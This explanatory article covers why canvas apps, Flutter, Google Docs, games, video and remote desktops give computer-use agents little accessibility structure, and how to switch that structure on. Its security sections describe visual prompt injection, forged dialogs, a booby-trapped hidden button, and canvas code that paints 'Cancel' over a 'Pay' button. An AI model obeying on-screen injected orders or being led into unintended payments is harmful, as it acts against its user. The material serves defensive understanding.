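# Interfaces that expose no reliable structure to AI agents: canvas apps, image-based controls, video, games and remote desktops

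## What an accessibility tree tells an agent, and which interfaces leave it empty

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the same interface a person would use, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Many programs also expose an accessibility tree, a structured, non-visual description of the interface that lists each element's role, name, state, position and available actions. Software provides the tree so that screen readers can read the interface aloud to blind users and test scripts can operate it, and agents now read it too. An app that draws its own buttons as pixels, a game, a video or a remote desktop may appear in the tree as a single node with nothing inside, which leaves the agent with only the screen image to work from.

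### The agent loop

Every computer-use agent works in a loop, in which it observes the interface, chooses an action, and observes again once the software has carried the action out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for running Claude models on a desktop, describes an image-based version of this loop. The user states a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, and the model replies with one or more actions, such as taking a screenshot, left-clicking at the point (512, 742), or typing a string. The developer's application performs them in order on a machine the developer controls and sends back the results, including any screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Every position is a pair of pixel coordinates, so the model has to find each control in the picture before it can click it. An agent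 that can observe the interface only in this way is called a screenshot-only agent.

An agent can also observe a webpage through its accessibility tree. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the companion toolset for webpages, the model can request this tree, in which each element has a reference such as ref_4, and then click ref_4 instead of a point on the screen. The reference still works after a layout shift that would make the coordinates wrong, and reading the tree often takes less processing than a screenshot. OpenAI also separates its tools this way, with one toolset for screenshots, mouse and keyboard and another for page text and controls.

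A screenshot can show the word "Send", but it usually does not show whether the word belongs to an enabled button, whether that button accepts a press command from software, or which control will receive the next keystroke. This example comes from *Tactile* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), a tool layer that gives desktop agents access to accessibility data. Screenshots, however, are always available. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on desktop, mobile and web, supports screenshots, accessibility trees and both together, but its main results use screenshots alone to avoid assuming that every application exposes clean structure.

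### The same form, twice

A browser first turns a page's markup into an internal model called the DOM, then derives the accessibility tree from it. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each object in the tree (name, description, role and state) and adds that the tree often records what a user can do with the element. Here is an invented payment form in the notation of Playwright's *Snapshots*, the documentation of a widely used browser-automation tool:

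```
- heading "Pay an invoice" [level=1] [ref=e2] [box=40,32,400,36]
- textbox "Amount" [ref=e4] [box=40,96,280,32]: "120.00"
- checkbox "Save this payee" [checked] [ref=e6] [box=40,144,20,20]
- iframe [ref=e7] [box=40,184,400,48]:
  - textbox "Card number" [ref=f1e2] [box=48,192,280,32]
- button "Pay" [disabled] [ref=e9] [box=40,248,96,36]
```

Each line gives an element's role, then its name in quotation marks. The brackets hold its state (checked, disabled), the reference an agent uses to address it, and its position as left edge, top edge, width and height in pixels. The amount already typed comes after the colon. Actions are implicit in the role, since a text box takes typing and a checkbox toggles. Desktop systems list actions explicitly. Liu and colleagues describe how a button on macOS may support an action called AXPress, which a program can invoke without moving the pointer.

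The card number is inside an iframe, a page embedded in another page. In this example, the iframe comes from a payment company. The prefix f1 in the card number's reference marks an element of the first embedded frame.

Now the developer rebuilds the form on a canvas, a page element into which a program paints pixels directly. A person sees no difference. The tree shrinks to this:

```
- canvas [ref=e2] [box=40,32,400,252]
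```

W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2023), the draft standard for what browsers pass on to each operating system, explains why the accessibility tree contains so little about a canvas. ARIA, the vocabulary of roles for web content, has no role for a canvas, so browsers report it as a graphic, an image or an unnamed group, depending on the platform. Any elements the developer has nested inside the canvas get their own entries, but without them the node is empty.

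| Field | Ordinary form | Painted form | Who supplies it in the ordinary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | text box, checkbox, button | canvas | the page's author, by choosing an element or assigning a role |
| Name | "Amount", "Pay" | none | the page's author |
| State | checked, disabled | none | the browser for built-in controls, the author for custom ones |
| Position | one rectangle per control | one rectangle for everything | the browser, from the author's layout |
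| Actions | type, toggle, press | none listed | the browser for built-in controls, the author for custom ones |
| Provenance | card field belongs to an embedded frame | everything belongs to the page with the canvas | the browser |

Provenance is evidence of which program, website or machine produced an element, independent of how the element looks. In the ordinary form, the browser records the address from which it loaded the embedded frame, and the author of the surrounding page cannot change that record. In the painted form, the browser records only which page owns the canvas. The painted card field may look identical to the payment company's field, but anything an agent types there goes to the page that painted it.

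### Who wrote the label

A full tree doesn't reliably show who its content comes from either, because the page's author supplies most of it. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree*, a guide for developers, explains that the browser builds the tree and developers make sure that elements have the right roles, names and descriptions. Nothing obliges developers to do this honestly. An author can give the name "Cancel" to a button that makes a payment, or write a heading in the name of the user's bank. For a custom element, W3C specifies that the browser use whatever valid role the author assigned.

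Each entry in the browser use tool's list of open tabs holds a title set by the page and an address that the browser supplies through the developer's application. If the title is "Example Bank", the agent learns only what the page's author typed, so it needs the address as evidence about the site. Similarly, a desktop operating system records which process owns a window, but the process chooses the text in the title bar. Structure is therefore evidence of origin only where the browser or operating system supplies the field, and Anthropic accordingly tells developers to treat everything a page supplies as untrusted input.

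### Absent, unlabelled, mismatched

The painted form is a case of absent structure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hybrid Computer Use* that each application determines what it exposes, and that content an application draws for itself may have no accessible elements at all. Their Microsoft Research interface combines code, accessibility data and screenshots. An opaque region is a rectangle of the screen that appears in the tree as one node with no usable contents. Some programs keep their structure switched off until other software requests it, so an empty tree does not prove that a program has no structure to expose.

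A tree can also have a node for each control but lack the names that would identify them. Playwright's *Vision Mode* gives the example of a gear icon without an accessible name. The agent reads the tree, finds no usable label, takes a screenshot, sees a gear at about (850, 45) and clicks that point. The settings panel that opens has an ordinary tree, so the agent goes back to using references.

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how often elements lack a written description in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. In the newer collection, from 2024, about 1.46 million elements needed a description under the paper's rule, and 43% had none. The share was 73% for input controls such as text fields and switches, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. For tappable graphics with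 no text of their own, it was 37%. These figures are upper bounds, because the tree cannot distinguish a decorative image from a meaningful one, and they cover only Android. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) proposes serving trees to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call tools. It describes unlabelled buttons and images as common on the web, even in apps that follow ARIA.

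Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the tappable graphics people touched in recorded demonstrations were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than other tappable graphics on the same screens. Benchmarks built from those demonstrations may therefore test agents on controls that are easier to identify than the ones around them, though the data cannot show whether this inflates scores.

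The remaining condition is structure that does not match the pixels. Liu and colleagues warn that real trees can be stale or misleading as well as incomplete. Wang and colleagues explain that controls move, disappear or come back as new objects under the same name, and that a long list may have no entries for items the program has not yet rendered. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind users, notes that the DOM, the accessibility tree and the visible state may all differ in dynamic web apps. Of these conditions, a mismatch is probably the most likely to mislead an agent. An agent that finds an empty node can tell that it must look at the picture, but a well-formed entry for a button that has moved gives it no reason to check.

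### The surfaces concerned

Canvas and WebGL apps, which include spreadsheets, maps, image editors and design tools, draw their own interface, in two dimensions or through the graphics card. To draw a rectangle in one, an agent in Playwright's vision mode takes a screenshot, drags from one coordinate to another and takes another screenshot to check the result. Some of these apps provide structure separately. In WHATWG's *Clarify how canvas fallback content relates to the accessibility tree*, a discussion among people who work on the HTML standard, one participant cites the cell grid of Google Sheets, which uses invisible page elements to provide accessibility and keyboard focus. Because such a structure is separate from the drawing, the two can stop matching.

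Controls drawn as images cause a smaller version of the same problem. A single icon usually has a node and lacks only a name, like the gear. A toolbar drawn as one large picture is worse, because the tree has a node for the picture but none for the buttons in it.

The accessibility tree for a video element can include the player's controls, but it has no nodes for anything shown in the video itself. TPGi's *The Browser Accessibility Tree* shows the controls in several browsers' trees, though the trees differ from one another. A download button in a recorded software tutorial looks like a button but does nothing, and a shared screen in a video call can show an entire desktop without giving the viewer's machine any of its structure.

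Games usually draw their menus with the same graphics engine as their scenery, so the operating system receives only a window of changing pixels. Timing is also a problem, because the picture may change before an agent's click arrives.

A remote desktop shows the screen of one machine, the guest, on another machine, where a program called the client displays it. VNC (Virtual Network Computing) and Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) are two common ways to connect, and a rented cloud machine may stream its desktop straight into a browser tab. The guest may well have a complete accessibility tree for every program it runs, but that tree normally stays on the guest, and the client's window contains a picture. Remote desktops hide the most structure of all these interfaces, because even the guest's system dialogs arrive as pixels.

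Besides canvas interfaces, embedded video and remote desktops, Anthropic lists two other cases where the tree often has no useful node: very long lists that load as the user scrolls, and elements inside frames from other websites. The card field in the payment form above might therefore be missing from some agents' trees, even though the page is built normally.

### Why an empty tree is also a security problem

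Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex agent completed a smaller share of Mac desktop tasks when the accessibility data was poor. Without their tool, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks where the key controls had useful data and 27.8% where critical steps lacked it. With the tool, the rates rose to 55.3% and 33.3%. Missing structure may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contain different tasks, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons. But the gain from the tool was also about half as large where the data was poor, as one would expect if the agent's success depended heavily on structure.

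Content on a screen can pose a security risk because the same model processes both the user's request and what the agent observes. Anthropic warns that instructions on webpages or in images may override those of the user. In visual prompt injection, an attacker places content on the screen to divert an agent from its user's task. This content may be a written order, such as an instruction in an advertisement to open a certain address, or a drawn control, such as a password box under a notice that the session has expired. Reading the accessibility tree doesn't prevent injection, because the name of a button or link can also contain malicious text.

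Structure gives an agent a way to check a suspicious element. If a webpage imitates a browser's permission dialog with ordinary page elements, those elements appear in the page's part of the tree, where a genuine browser dialog would not be. If the same imitation is painted inside an opaque region, the agent can't make that check. On a web canvas, it can still reason that a genuine browser dialog would not appear inside a page's drawing. In a remote desktop it can't, because the guest's genuine password prompt and a forged one on a website open in the guest's browser both reach the client as part of one picture. Refusing every prompt without provenance would mean refusing the genuine one too.

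## Finding out why the tree is empty and switching structure on

An accessibility tree is sometimes empty only because it hasn't been switched on. Many browsers and app frameworks build the tree only when they detect a screen reader or the user asks for it, because keeping it up to date takes processing time. An agent that gives up too early has to find every control in a screenshot, even though pressing one button might have given it a list of them.

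### A diagnostic procedure

An agent can work through these causes from top to bottom.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tree has few nodes and the screenshot shows a blank page or a loading indicator | The page is still loading | Wait a second or two, then read both again | Continue once the expected control is in the tree |
| A background tab or second window has no tree | The program exposes only what is visible, or only its main window | Bring the tab or window to the front and read again | Keep it in front, or use the main window |
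| The screenshot shows many controls, but the tree has only an empty window, a few text fields or a button named "Enable accessibility" | Accessibility support is off | Press the button, or start a screen reader, and read again | Leave support on through the app, the browser or the operating system |
| Nodes have roles and positions but no names | The developer supplied no labels | Compare each node's rectangle with the screenshot | Identify the control from the picture, then click it through its reference |
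| A list stops early or lacks an item that should be there | The program creates items only as they come near the visible area | Scroll a little and read again | Scroll in steps and combine the results, or use the app's search |
| A large painted area remains one empty node after all of this | The surface has no structure | None beyond the tests above | Export the content, use the app's programming interface or work from pixels |

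Waiting and reading the tree again come first because they change nothing in the app. Switching support on comes before the tests for names and list items because there may be no nodes to test until then. The last row applies when the other explanations have been ruled out, and it is never quite certain because some programs expose their structure only to particular screen readers.

An agent can press a hidden button or use a keyboard shortcut on its own, but whoever set it up usually has to restart a browser with a different setting or run a command on the machine.

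### Chromium, Electron and Java

Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome, controls accessibility through a set of switches. One makes the browser's own buttons and menus accessible, another does the same for webpages, and others add detail. The browser normally turns them on when it detects assistive technology, using methods that differ between operating systems and may involve heuristics. It turns on an extra switch for screen readers but not for other tools, such as form fillers. An agent that reads the tree through the operating system may therefore get less detail than a screen reader would, or nothing if the browser doesn't detect the agent.

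The person running the agent can launch the browser with the flag `--force-renderer-accessibility` instead of relying on detection. Chromium's source code defines four values for the flag: basic, form-controls, complete and on-screen. If the tree fills up after a restart with this flag, it was empty because accessibility support had not been switched on. Agents that drive the browser through an automation tool such as Playwright generally don't need the flag, because the tool produces its own description of the page.

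Chromium delays any change to a hidden tab's switches until the tab becomes visible, and a tab that it has never drawn reports all its switches as off. An agent that opens ten search results in background tabs and reads each one might wrongly conclude that all ten pages lack structure.

Many desktop programs are web apps packaged with Chromium, using a framework called Electron. They turn accessibility on when they detect assistive technology, as the browser does. Electron's *Accessibility* also describes two ways to turn it on manually. The developer can call a function inside the app, for example from a preferences menu. On macOS, outside software can also set the running program's AXManualAccessibility attribute to true. An agent with access to the macOS accessibility interface can do this itself, without starting a screen reader or changing the app.

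Java programs on Windows reach assistive technology through Java Access Bridge, which is off by default. Oracle's *Enabling and Testing Java Access Bridge* explains how to turn it on with the command `jabswitch -enable` or through the Windows Control Panel. The Java development kit includes jaccesswalker, a tool that displays a program's accessibility hierarchy. If jaccesswalker shows controls that the agent cannot see, the fault probably lies in the connection between the program and the agent. If it shows nothing while the bridge is on, the program probably supplies no structure.

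### Flutter's hidden button

Flutter is Google's framework for building one app that runs on phones, desktops and the web. On the web, it paints the whole interface on a single canvas. Flutter's *Web accessibility* describes a layer that translates the semantics tree, the app's internal description of its controls, into HTML elements that a screen reader can use. This layer is off by default for performance reasons, and the user turns it on by pressing an invisible button named "Enable accessibility".

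A case study by Flutter includes the markup for this button, which measures one pixel by one pixel and, in a full-page app, lies just outside the top left corner of the page. An agent can't see the button in a screenshot or click it by coordinates, but it can press it by reference because the button has an entry in the accessibility tree. Some automation tools won't click an element outside the visible page and have to send the click event directly to the element instead.

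Suppose the developer of the payment form in the previous section had built it in Flutter. Before activation, the tree might look like this:

```
- button "Enable accessibility" [ref=e2]
```

After activation, leaving out the card field, it might look like this:

```
- text: Pay an invoice
- textbox [ref=e5] [box=40,96,280,32]: "120.00"
- checkbox "Save this payee" [checked] [ref=e6] [box=40,144,20,20]
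- button "Pay" [disabled] [ref=e7] [box=40,248,96,36]
```

Flutter calculates the layout itself, so it can place each hidden element exactly over the painted control. A button's element has a role, a name and a response to clicks, so the agent can use the element's reference instead of coordinates. The text box in this example has no name because Flutter's text fields lacked labels in the case study, where a screen reader announced them only as blank edit fields. The Flutter team planned to fix this.

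Even while the layer is off, Flutter places a real HTML input over a text field so that browser features such as autofill work. A tree that contains only text fields therefore suggests a Flutter app whose layer nobody has turned on. In the forum thread *Flutter web doesn't build semantics nodes for performance reasons*, a developer reported this symptom even though the VoiceOver screen reader was running. Webpages generally cannot detect a screen reader, so starting one does not press Flutter's button.

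Even after activation, the tree may not contain all of a long list. In I/O Flip, the case study's example game, the player picks a team from a scrolling wheel. The tree contains the visible teams and a few above and below them, and nothing in it indicates that there are more. An agent looking for a team further down could easily report that the team doesn't exist. It would find other teams by scrolling the wheel and reading the tree again.

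Uno Platform, another framework for cross-platform apps, uses a similar hidden element with the same name and also gives performance as the reason. Its accessibility layer starts when the user first presses Tab, and the user must then activate the hidden element to get the full tree. An agent that finds an empty tree in an unfamiliar canvas app can therefore try pressing Tab once and looking for a button named "Enable accessibility". Developers who want agents to use their Flutter apps can avoid this step by calling `ensureSemantics()` when the app starts.

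### Google Docs

Google (2021) announced that Google Docs would switch from displaying documents as HTML to drawing them on a canvas, to improve performance and make content look more consistent across platforms. It warned that some Chrome extensions might stop working because they relied on specific parts of the page's HTML. An agent that reads a document's text from the page also relies on that HTML. Google advised developers to move to its add-ons framework, which accesses documents through supported interfaces.

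The announcement worried blind users, and about two weeks later Google added an assurance that the change would not affect screen reader compatibility. *Google Announces Seismic Change to Docs*, an article by the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, reports that a test of Google's updated sample document found only rudimentary support. The test dates from 2021 and covers a demonstration file, so it is weak evidence of how well Docs works now.

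Google Docs currently has a screen reader mode. According to Google, users can turn it on from the accessibility settings in the Tools menu, or by pressing Ctrl+Alt+Z on Windows or Command+Option+Z on a Mac. On ChromeOS, it starts automatically with the built-in screen reader. When a document opens with the mode on, the user hears "Screen reader support enabled", and an agent can check for this message.

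This mode is much less useful to an agent than Flutter's. Google tells users to treat Docs as an application instead of a webpage and to turn off the screen reader features for browsing a page freely. Docs then relies heavily on live announcements, which are short messages it places in a hidden part of the page for a screen reader to speak immediately. It announces the relevant text as the user types or moves the cursor. An agent that reads the tree once may find the latest announcement, perhaps a single word or line, instead of the document.

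To collect a whole document this way, the agent would have to move the cursor through it, record each announcement, and filter out notices about collaborators entering or leaving the file, which Docs gives unless the user turns them off. For anything longer than a paragraph, exporting the file or using Google's programming interface is probably more reliable. A separate braille mode sends content to a braille display and speeds up movement by character, but Google suggests turning it off if Sheets or Slides responds poorly. The menus and toolbars have names that a screen reader can announce, so the agent can still operate them through the tree.

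### Game engines

A game engine is the software on which developers build a game. Unity, one of the most widely used engines, introduced screen reader support for Android and iOS in version 6.0 and extended it to Windows and macOS in version 6.3. A game can now expose buttons, sliders, toggles, text fields and dropdown lists, with their names and states.

The engine does not produce this automatically. Unity's *Introduction to the Accessibility module* explains that the developer has to create a node for each element and write code to update it when the picture changes. When a player presses a button through a screen reader, Unity passes the event to the game, and the developer's code has to carry out the click. A game built in the newest version of Unity may therefore expose as little as one built in an old version. Unity's *The architecture and performance of the Accessibility module* also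 advises developers to create nodes only for important elements that are visible on screen, so even a careful developer's tree may be partial.

A Unity game's accessibility hierarchy takes effect only while a screen reader is on, according to Unity's *AssistiveSupport.activeHierarchy*. Unity discards the hierarchy when the screen reader stops, and the game has to supply it again the next time one starts. Content in additional windows never reaches the screen reader. Unity's accessibility module supports only TalkBack on Android, VoiceOver on Apple devices and Narrator on Windows, so an agent reading the Windows accessibility interface directly may find an empty window even if the developer did everything correctly. Starting Narrator and reading the window again would test whether this is the cause.

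Godot, an open-source engine, does more by default. Version 4.5 added experimental screen reader support to its standard interface elements through AccessKit, a library that passes accessibility data to the operating system. The project settings offer three modes. Auto, the default, processes accessibility updates only while an assistive app is active, Always Active processes them continuously, and Disabled turns the feature off. Inspection tools such as Accessibility Insights for Windows do not count as assistive apps, so developers who use them must choose Always Active. An agent may well need the same setting.

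In the forum thread *How do I actually go about testing accessibility features?*, a Godot developer reports that Narrator could not focus any element in the game window and Accessibility Insights found nothing inside it. The developer traced the empty tree to a custom engine build that lacked a required library. The inactive mode would have been a reasonable guess, but starting a screen reader could not have fixed this problem.

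Godot's support also varies within a single game. In *Making Control node focusable by screenreader*, a thread about version 4.7, a developer reports that buttons work well and that a new property can expose containers, which screen readers otherwise skip. The new property did not apply to the game's board, a grid of hexagons built from a more basic type of element. In a game like this, an agent could use the tree for the menus but would need screenshots for the board.

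### Controls without names

Even after activation, a control may have no name, like the gear icon in Playwright's example. Image buttons are especially prone to this because they have no visible text to supply one. The node still has a position and a reference, so the agent needs the picture only to work out what the control does. It can crop the screenshot to the node's rectangle, identify the icon and click through the reference. Chromium also has an optional image-labelling feature, but it works only when the extra switch for screen readers is also on, and its labels are the software's interpretation of the image.

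Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared two collections of Android screens. Rico (2017) contains 66,261 screens from a crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. From AndroidControl (2024), they used 49,822 screens recorded while people carried out tasks. They processed 17.4 million elements in total and excluded any that were invisible or had no area.

Under the study's rule, an element needed a description if it showed no text and was either an image or a control the user could operate. The rule exempted containers and embedded webpages. About 1.97 million elements needed a description, and the study defines label coverage as the share of these that had one. To check the rule, two people classified 300 elements by hand and agreed on 93.3% of the label judgements. They disagreed most often about whether an image was decorative.

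| Elements that needed a description | Rico, 2017 | AndroidControl, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

The collections in this table differ in how researchers chose the apps, how they captured the screens and which versions of Android they used, so the study does not measure progress over the seven years. The apps in AndroidControl had to support task demonstrations, so they were probably better maintained than the apps in Rico, which alone would raise their coverage. To measure progress, researchers would need to follow the same apps from one version to the next. The difference in coverage between AndroidControl and Rico still holds under five versions of the coding rule, ranging from 29.6 to 40.2 percentage points.

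Input controls have the lowest coverage in both collections, and a wrong guess there could put a card number or password in the wrong field. Some of these controls may still have usable names, since screen readers can also use associated labels and the text of nested elements. In Rico, coverage also differed little by user rating, at 19.38% in apps rated below 3.5 and 17.61% in apps rated above 4.5.

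A description can also be present but useless. In Rico, 10.25% of descriptions were placeholders, such as the word "button" on a button, compared with 1.95% in AndroidControl. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found these with a list of patterns, which would miss wrong but fluent descriptions.

### What activation costs, and whose labels it produces

The most direct drawback is slower performance. When the case study appeared, the Flutter team expected that turning its layer on for everyone would noticeably slow a significant number of apps, partly because the hidden elements have to move whenever the user scrolls. Unity describes the performance impact of updates as minimal for typical interfaces. Switching from one hierarchy to another has a larger impact, especially on iOS, and that impact grows with the size of the hierarchy.

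Starting a screen reader can also change how the device responds to input. In Unity's example, a single tap normally activates a button but only announces it when a screen reader is on. *iOS Accessibility Options in Unity* explains that a Unity game on iOS without native support may not respond at all while the screen reader is running. An agent that turns on VoiceOver to get a tree may therefore lose the ability to tap. If it turns VoiceOver off again, Unity discards the tree.

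Structure that is off by default also gets less testing. Field (2019) pointed out in *Change to debug mode for Semantics* that many Flutter developers never turned on an accessibility service while building their apps and so missed mistakes in the semantics tree. One developer using a test release of Unity 6.3 found that supplying a hierarchy while Narrator was running crashed the game on Windows 10. Unity later fixed the fault, but an agent that activates a rarely used feature is more likely than most users to encounter such faults.

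An attacker can add a hidden button named "Enable accessibility" to any webpage and make it do something else, so an agent should press one only on a page where it would press an unfamiliar button. The labels that appear afterwards are no more trustworthy than those on an ordinary webpage, because Flutter generates them from the developer's code and Unity passes on whatever the developer wrote. The agent still has to check them against what the app draws on screen.

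## Checking the structure a canvas app supplies for its own drawing

A canvas app can supply a parallel structure, which is a set of hidden elements that describe what the app has painted. In most such apps, only the developer's code keeps these elements consistent with the picture, so an agent that reads them may be relying on a description that is out of date or was wrong from the start.

### Elements inside the canvas and elements on top of it

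Web developers call the HTML elements nested inside a canvas its fallback content. Browsers that support canvas don't display this content, but they include it in the accessibility tree. ics.media's *HTML-in-Canvas API*, an article for web developers, gives the example of a chart with its data in a table inside the canvas, but says developers rarely do this. *Accessible Hardware Accelerated Graphics (and WebGL)*, a guide from the makers of the Quorum programming language, describes a hidden HTML version of each meaningful object in a drawing.

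The browser does not normally lay out fallback content, so an agent may learn that a "Pay" button exists but not where the app has painted it. Apps that place invisible elements over the canvas, as Flutter does, avoid this problem. Each element has a rectangle, and a click inside it reaches the element before the canvas. A visible overlay is simpler still, because the browser paints the same element that it lists in the tree and developers have no second version to maintain. *HTML-in-Canvas*, from the documentation of the PlayCanvas web game engine, suggests showing a panel this way, as an ordinary page element in front of the canvas, when a browser lacks newer features.

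The HTML standard once included a feature called hit regions. A participant in the WHATWG discussion of fallback content recalls that they linked areas of a canvas's pixels to elements inside it, and calls the design solid. An agent could have used them to find the pixels the developer had assigned to the "Pay" button, but the developer could still have painted anything there.

### Why the two versions drift apart

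Canvas drawing is "immediate mode", which means the browser carries out a command, such as filling a rectangle, and keeps only the resulting pixels. It has no record that the rectangle was a button. If the developer also maintains an element for the button, the app must update both the drawing and the element whenever the button changes. When someone scrolls a spreadsheet by one row, the app must repaint the grid and also move or rewrite the hidden element for each visible cell. If it misses one, the agent reads last month's rent from a cell that now shows this month's.

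People who work on web standards were already discussing this cost in a 2009 exchange. Henri Sivonen objected that keeping a full set of elements largely defeats the purpose of immediate mode, and that developers willing to do it might as well use SVG, an image format whose shapes are page elements. Berjon (2009) had experimented with the approach and saw some benefit in it, since the tree a developer maintains for a canvas is little more than a list.

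Text is especially easy to leave out because a script can pass a sentence to the canvas as a string, and the browser paints it without creating an element. Atkinson objected to a text-animation proposal for this reason on behalf of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features. Browsers could in principle expose such strings automatically, but TAG reported significant concerns that the result would be noisy and perhaps unreliable for people using assistive technology.

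Developers also tend to neglect hidden elements, as they do Flutter's semantics tree. W3C's *ARIA WG* (2026), the minutes of an April meeting of the group that maintains ARIA, records James Craig's view that an older proposal called "canvas shadow DOM" made the mistake of serving only accessibility. Every developer has a reason to maintain a feature with a mainstream use. Mainstream use also removes a privacy problem, because a page can use an accessibility-only feature to detect who relies on assistive technology. A hostile page could presumably detect agents the same way and show them a different description.

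### HTML-in-Canvas step by step

HTML-in-Canvas is a new browser feature that lets a script draw a real page element into a canvas, so that the picture and the description start from the same source. Here is the invented payment form again, without its card field:

```
<canvas id="pay" width="400" height="252" content="drawable">
  <form id="invoice" drawable>
    <h1>Pay an invoice</h1>
    <label>Amount <input value="120.00"></label>
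    <label><input type="checkbox" checked> Save this payee</label>
    <button>Pay</button>
  </form>
</canvas>
<script>
  const surface = document.getElementById("pay");
  const invoice = document.getElementById("invoice");
  const pen = surface.getContext("2d");
  surface.addEventListener("paint", () => {
    pen.reset();
    pen.drawElementImage(invoice, 0, 0);
  });
  surface.requestPaint();
</script>
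```

It works as follows:

1. The attribute `content="drawable"` makes the browser lay out the elements inside the canvas, which gives each one a size and a position. The `drawable` attribute marks the form as something a script may draw. Nothing is visible yet.
2. `requestPaint()` triggers the first paint event. Just before the event, the browser records a snapshot of how the canvas's child elements look.
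3. The script responds by clearing the canvas and calling `drawElementImage()`, which copies the form's snapshot into the canvas.
4. When someone clicks the picture of the amount field, the browser sends the click to the real, invisible field in the same place.
5. Typing a digit changes how the field looks, so the browser fires another paint event and the script draws the form again.

The accessibility tree now has a text box, a checkbox and a button, each with a name and a rectangle, instead of the single empty node it had for the painted form. Chrome for Developers lists AI agents, screen readers, translation and the browser's in-page search as beneficiaries.

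Clicks reach the right control only if the invisible element lies exactly under its picture. In a 2D canvas, the browser keeps the two aligned, even when the script moves, scales or rotates the drawing. In WebGL and WebGPU, the script draws the element into a texture, an image that the graphics card applies to a surface in a 3D scene, and the browser cannot determine where that surface appears on the screen. The developer has to calculate the position and pass it to the browser with `updateElementGeometry()`. In PlayCanvas's example, the code does this on every frame, because the panel moves on screen whenever the camera does.

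A tool that looks for these canvases in Chrome today should check for `content="drawable"`. Guides from earlier in 2026 describe a different version. WICG's *HTML-in-Canvas*, the proposal's explainer, uses an attribute called `layoutsubtree` and requires the page author to copy the position back to the element, even in 2D.

A script can read a canvas's pixels, so the browser leaves some things out of the drawing, including the colours of visited links, spelling underlines and any content from another website. The payment company's card field can't appear in the drawing because it sits in an embedded frame from the company's website. The developer would have to lay that frame over the canvas as an ordinary element. A card field drawn in the canvas itself is therefore not the payment company's live frame, whatever logo is next to it.

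### Release and standards positions

According to PlayCanvas's documentation, the feature is on by default from Chrome 157, and other browsers do not support it yet. ics.media dates that release to November 2026. On 23 November, the W3C TAG's public review record, *Incubation* (2026), noted that the feature had shipped in Chrome.

The other browser makers have not committed themselves. In June, Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* listed "no signal" from both WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and Gecko, the engine behind Firefox. Mozilla had not objected to the proposal advancing to the stage where its rough shape is agreed, but it was concerned about compatibility and fingerprinting, where a site identifies people by small differences in how their browsers draw. By August, neither Apple nor Mozilla had published a formal position, according to ics.media. But WebKit developers had begun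 an experimental implementation in July, and later comments in their discussion pointed towards support. The proposal has since reached stage 3, "Committed", in WHATWG's process.

TAG told the developers in August that it strongly supported the proposal's goals but that the proposal needed more work. In the November discussion, one member did not want to close the review as "satisfied" while accessibility issues remained open, and agreed to draft a closing comment along the lines of "proceed with caution".

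For now, an agent will encounter HTML-in-Canvas only in Chrome and only where developers have adopted it. At the April meeting, Philip Rogers, a Google engineer who works on the feature, named Google Docs as a possible candidate. Rogers said an app could adopt it piece by piece, but full adoption would take significant refactoring.

### How the drawing and the elements can still differ

According to WICG's explainer, elements drawn into a canvas will match their fallback content. That is a reasonable description of a page that redraws its elements on every paint event and paints nothing else. But a script can still paint anything on the canvas, and many ordinary apps will mix drawn elements with other pixels.

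If a developer draws a pie chart's labels with HTML-in-Canvas, their text appears in the tree, but the slices are still only pixels. An agent can read "Rent" and "Food" but can't tell from the tree which slice is larger.

A drawing can also become outdated. In one of ics.media's demos, a button copies a card into the canvas once, and no paint event refreshes it. The card contains a clock and a text field. The real clock keeps running and the real field still accepts typing, but the picture doesn't change. An agent that types into this field and then takes a screenshot would see no change and might type the text again. Rogers (2026) confirmed to TAG that the page's own script is ultimately responsible for updating the canvas, so the browser can't prevent this.

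The tree may include elements that are not drawn on the canvas. The ARIA group debated this in July, according to another set of minutes titled W3C's *ARIA WG* (2026). Rogers was inclined to expose everything inside the canvas by default, including elements not marked as drawable, because these may hold the labels for those that are. Another participant called this a serious "foot gun", since developers could easily forget to hide what they had not drawn. Others thought that too much content was better than missing content, and that developers could hide the excess as they do elsewhere on the web. An agent therefore can't assume that the user can see every control in the tree.

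Rogers also told TAG that a script can make an element fully transparent but leave it clickable. A script can also draw the same element twice, but at most one copy responds to clicks because there is still only one real element. The August redesign deliberately allows extra copies for effects such as reflections.

In other cases the page replaces the element's appearance completely. One of the proposal's demos shows a slider that looks like jelly, with an ordinary HTML slider behind it. At the April meeting, a participant noticed that the jelly slider gave no sign of keyboard focus, and Rogers said the team had neglected to draw one. A custom drawing could also omit other states, such as "disabled" or "checked".

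An attacker can create a difference deliberately. On the payment form, it takes four more lines after the call that draws the form:

```
pen.fillStyle = "white";
pen.fillRect(0, 216, 96, 36);
pen.fillStyle = "black";
pen.fillText("Cancel", 28, 238);
```

The screen now shows "Cancel" where the button was, but the tree still lists a button named "Pay", and clicking the word "Cancel" presses "Pay". An agent that relies only on screenshots would make the payment when it meant to back out. Stricter rules for `drawElementImage()` would not help much because, as Rogers pointed out to TAG, a script can always read pixels from a canvas and write them back. In WebGL, the page's author reports where each element is, so an attacker can place the clickable area of "Pay" over a picture of "Cancel" without drawing over the button.

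### Comparing the name with the pixels

The browser would be the best place to detect such differences, because it carries out every drawing command. Rogers told the ARIA group in July that capturing what a page had actually drawn would be ideal, but that the team had tried and failed for several technical reasons. An agent therefore has to compare the two versions itself.

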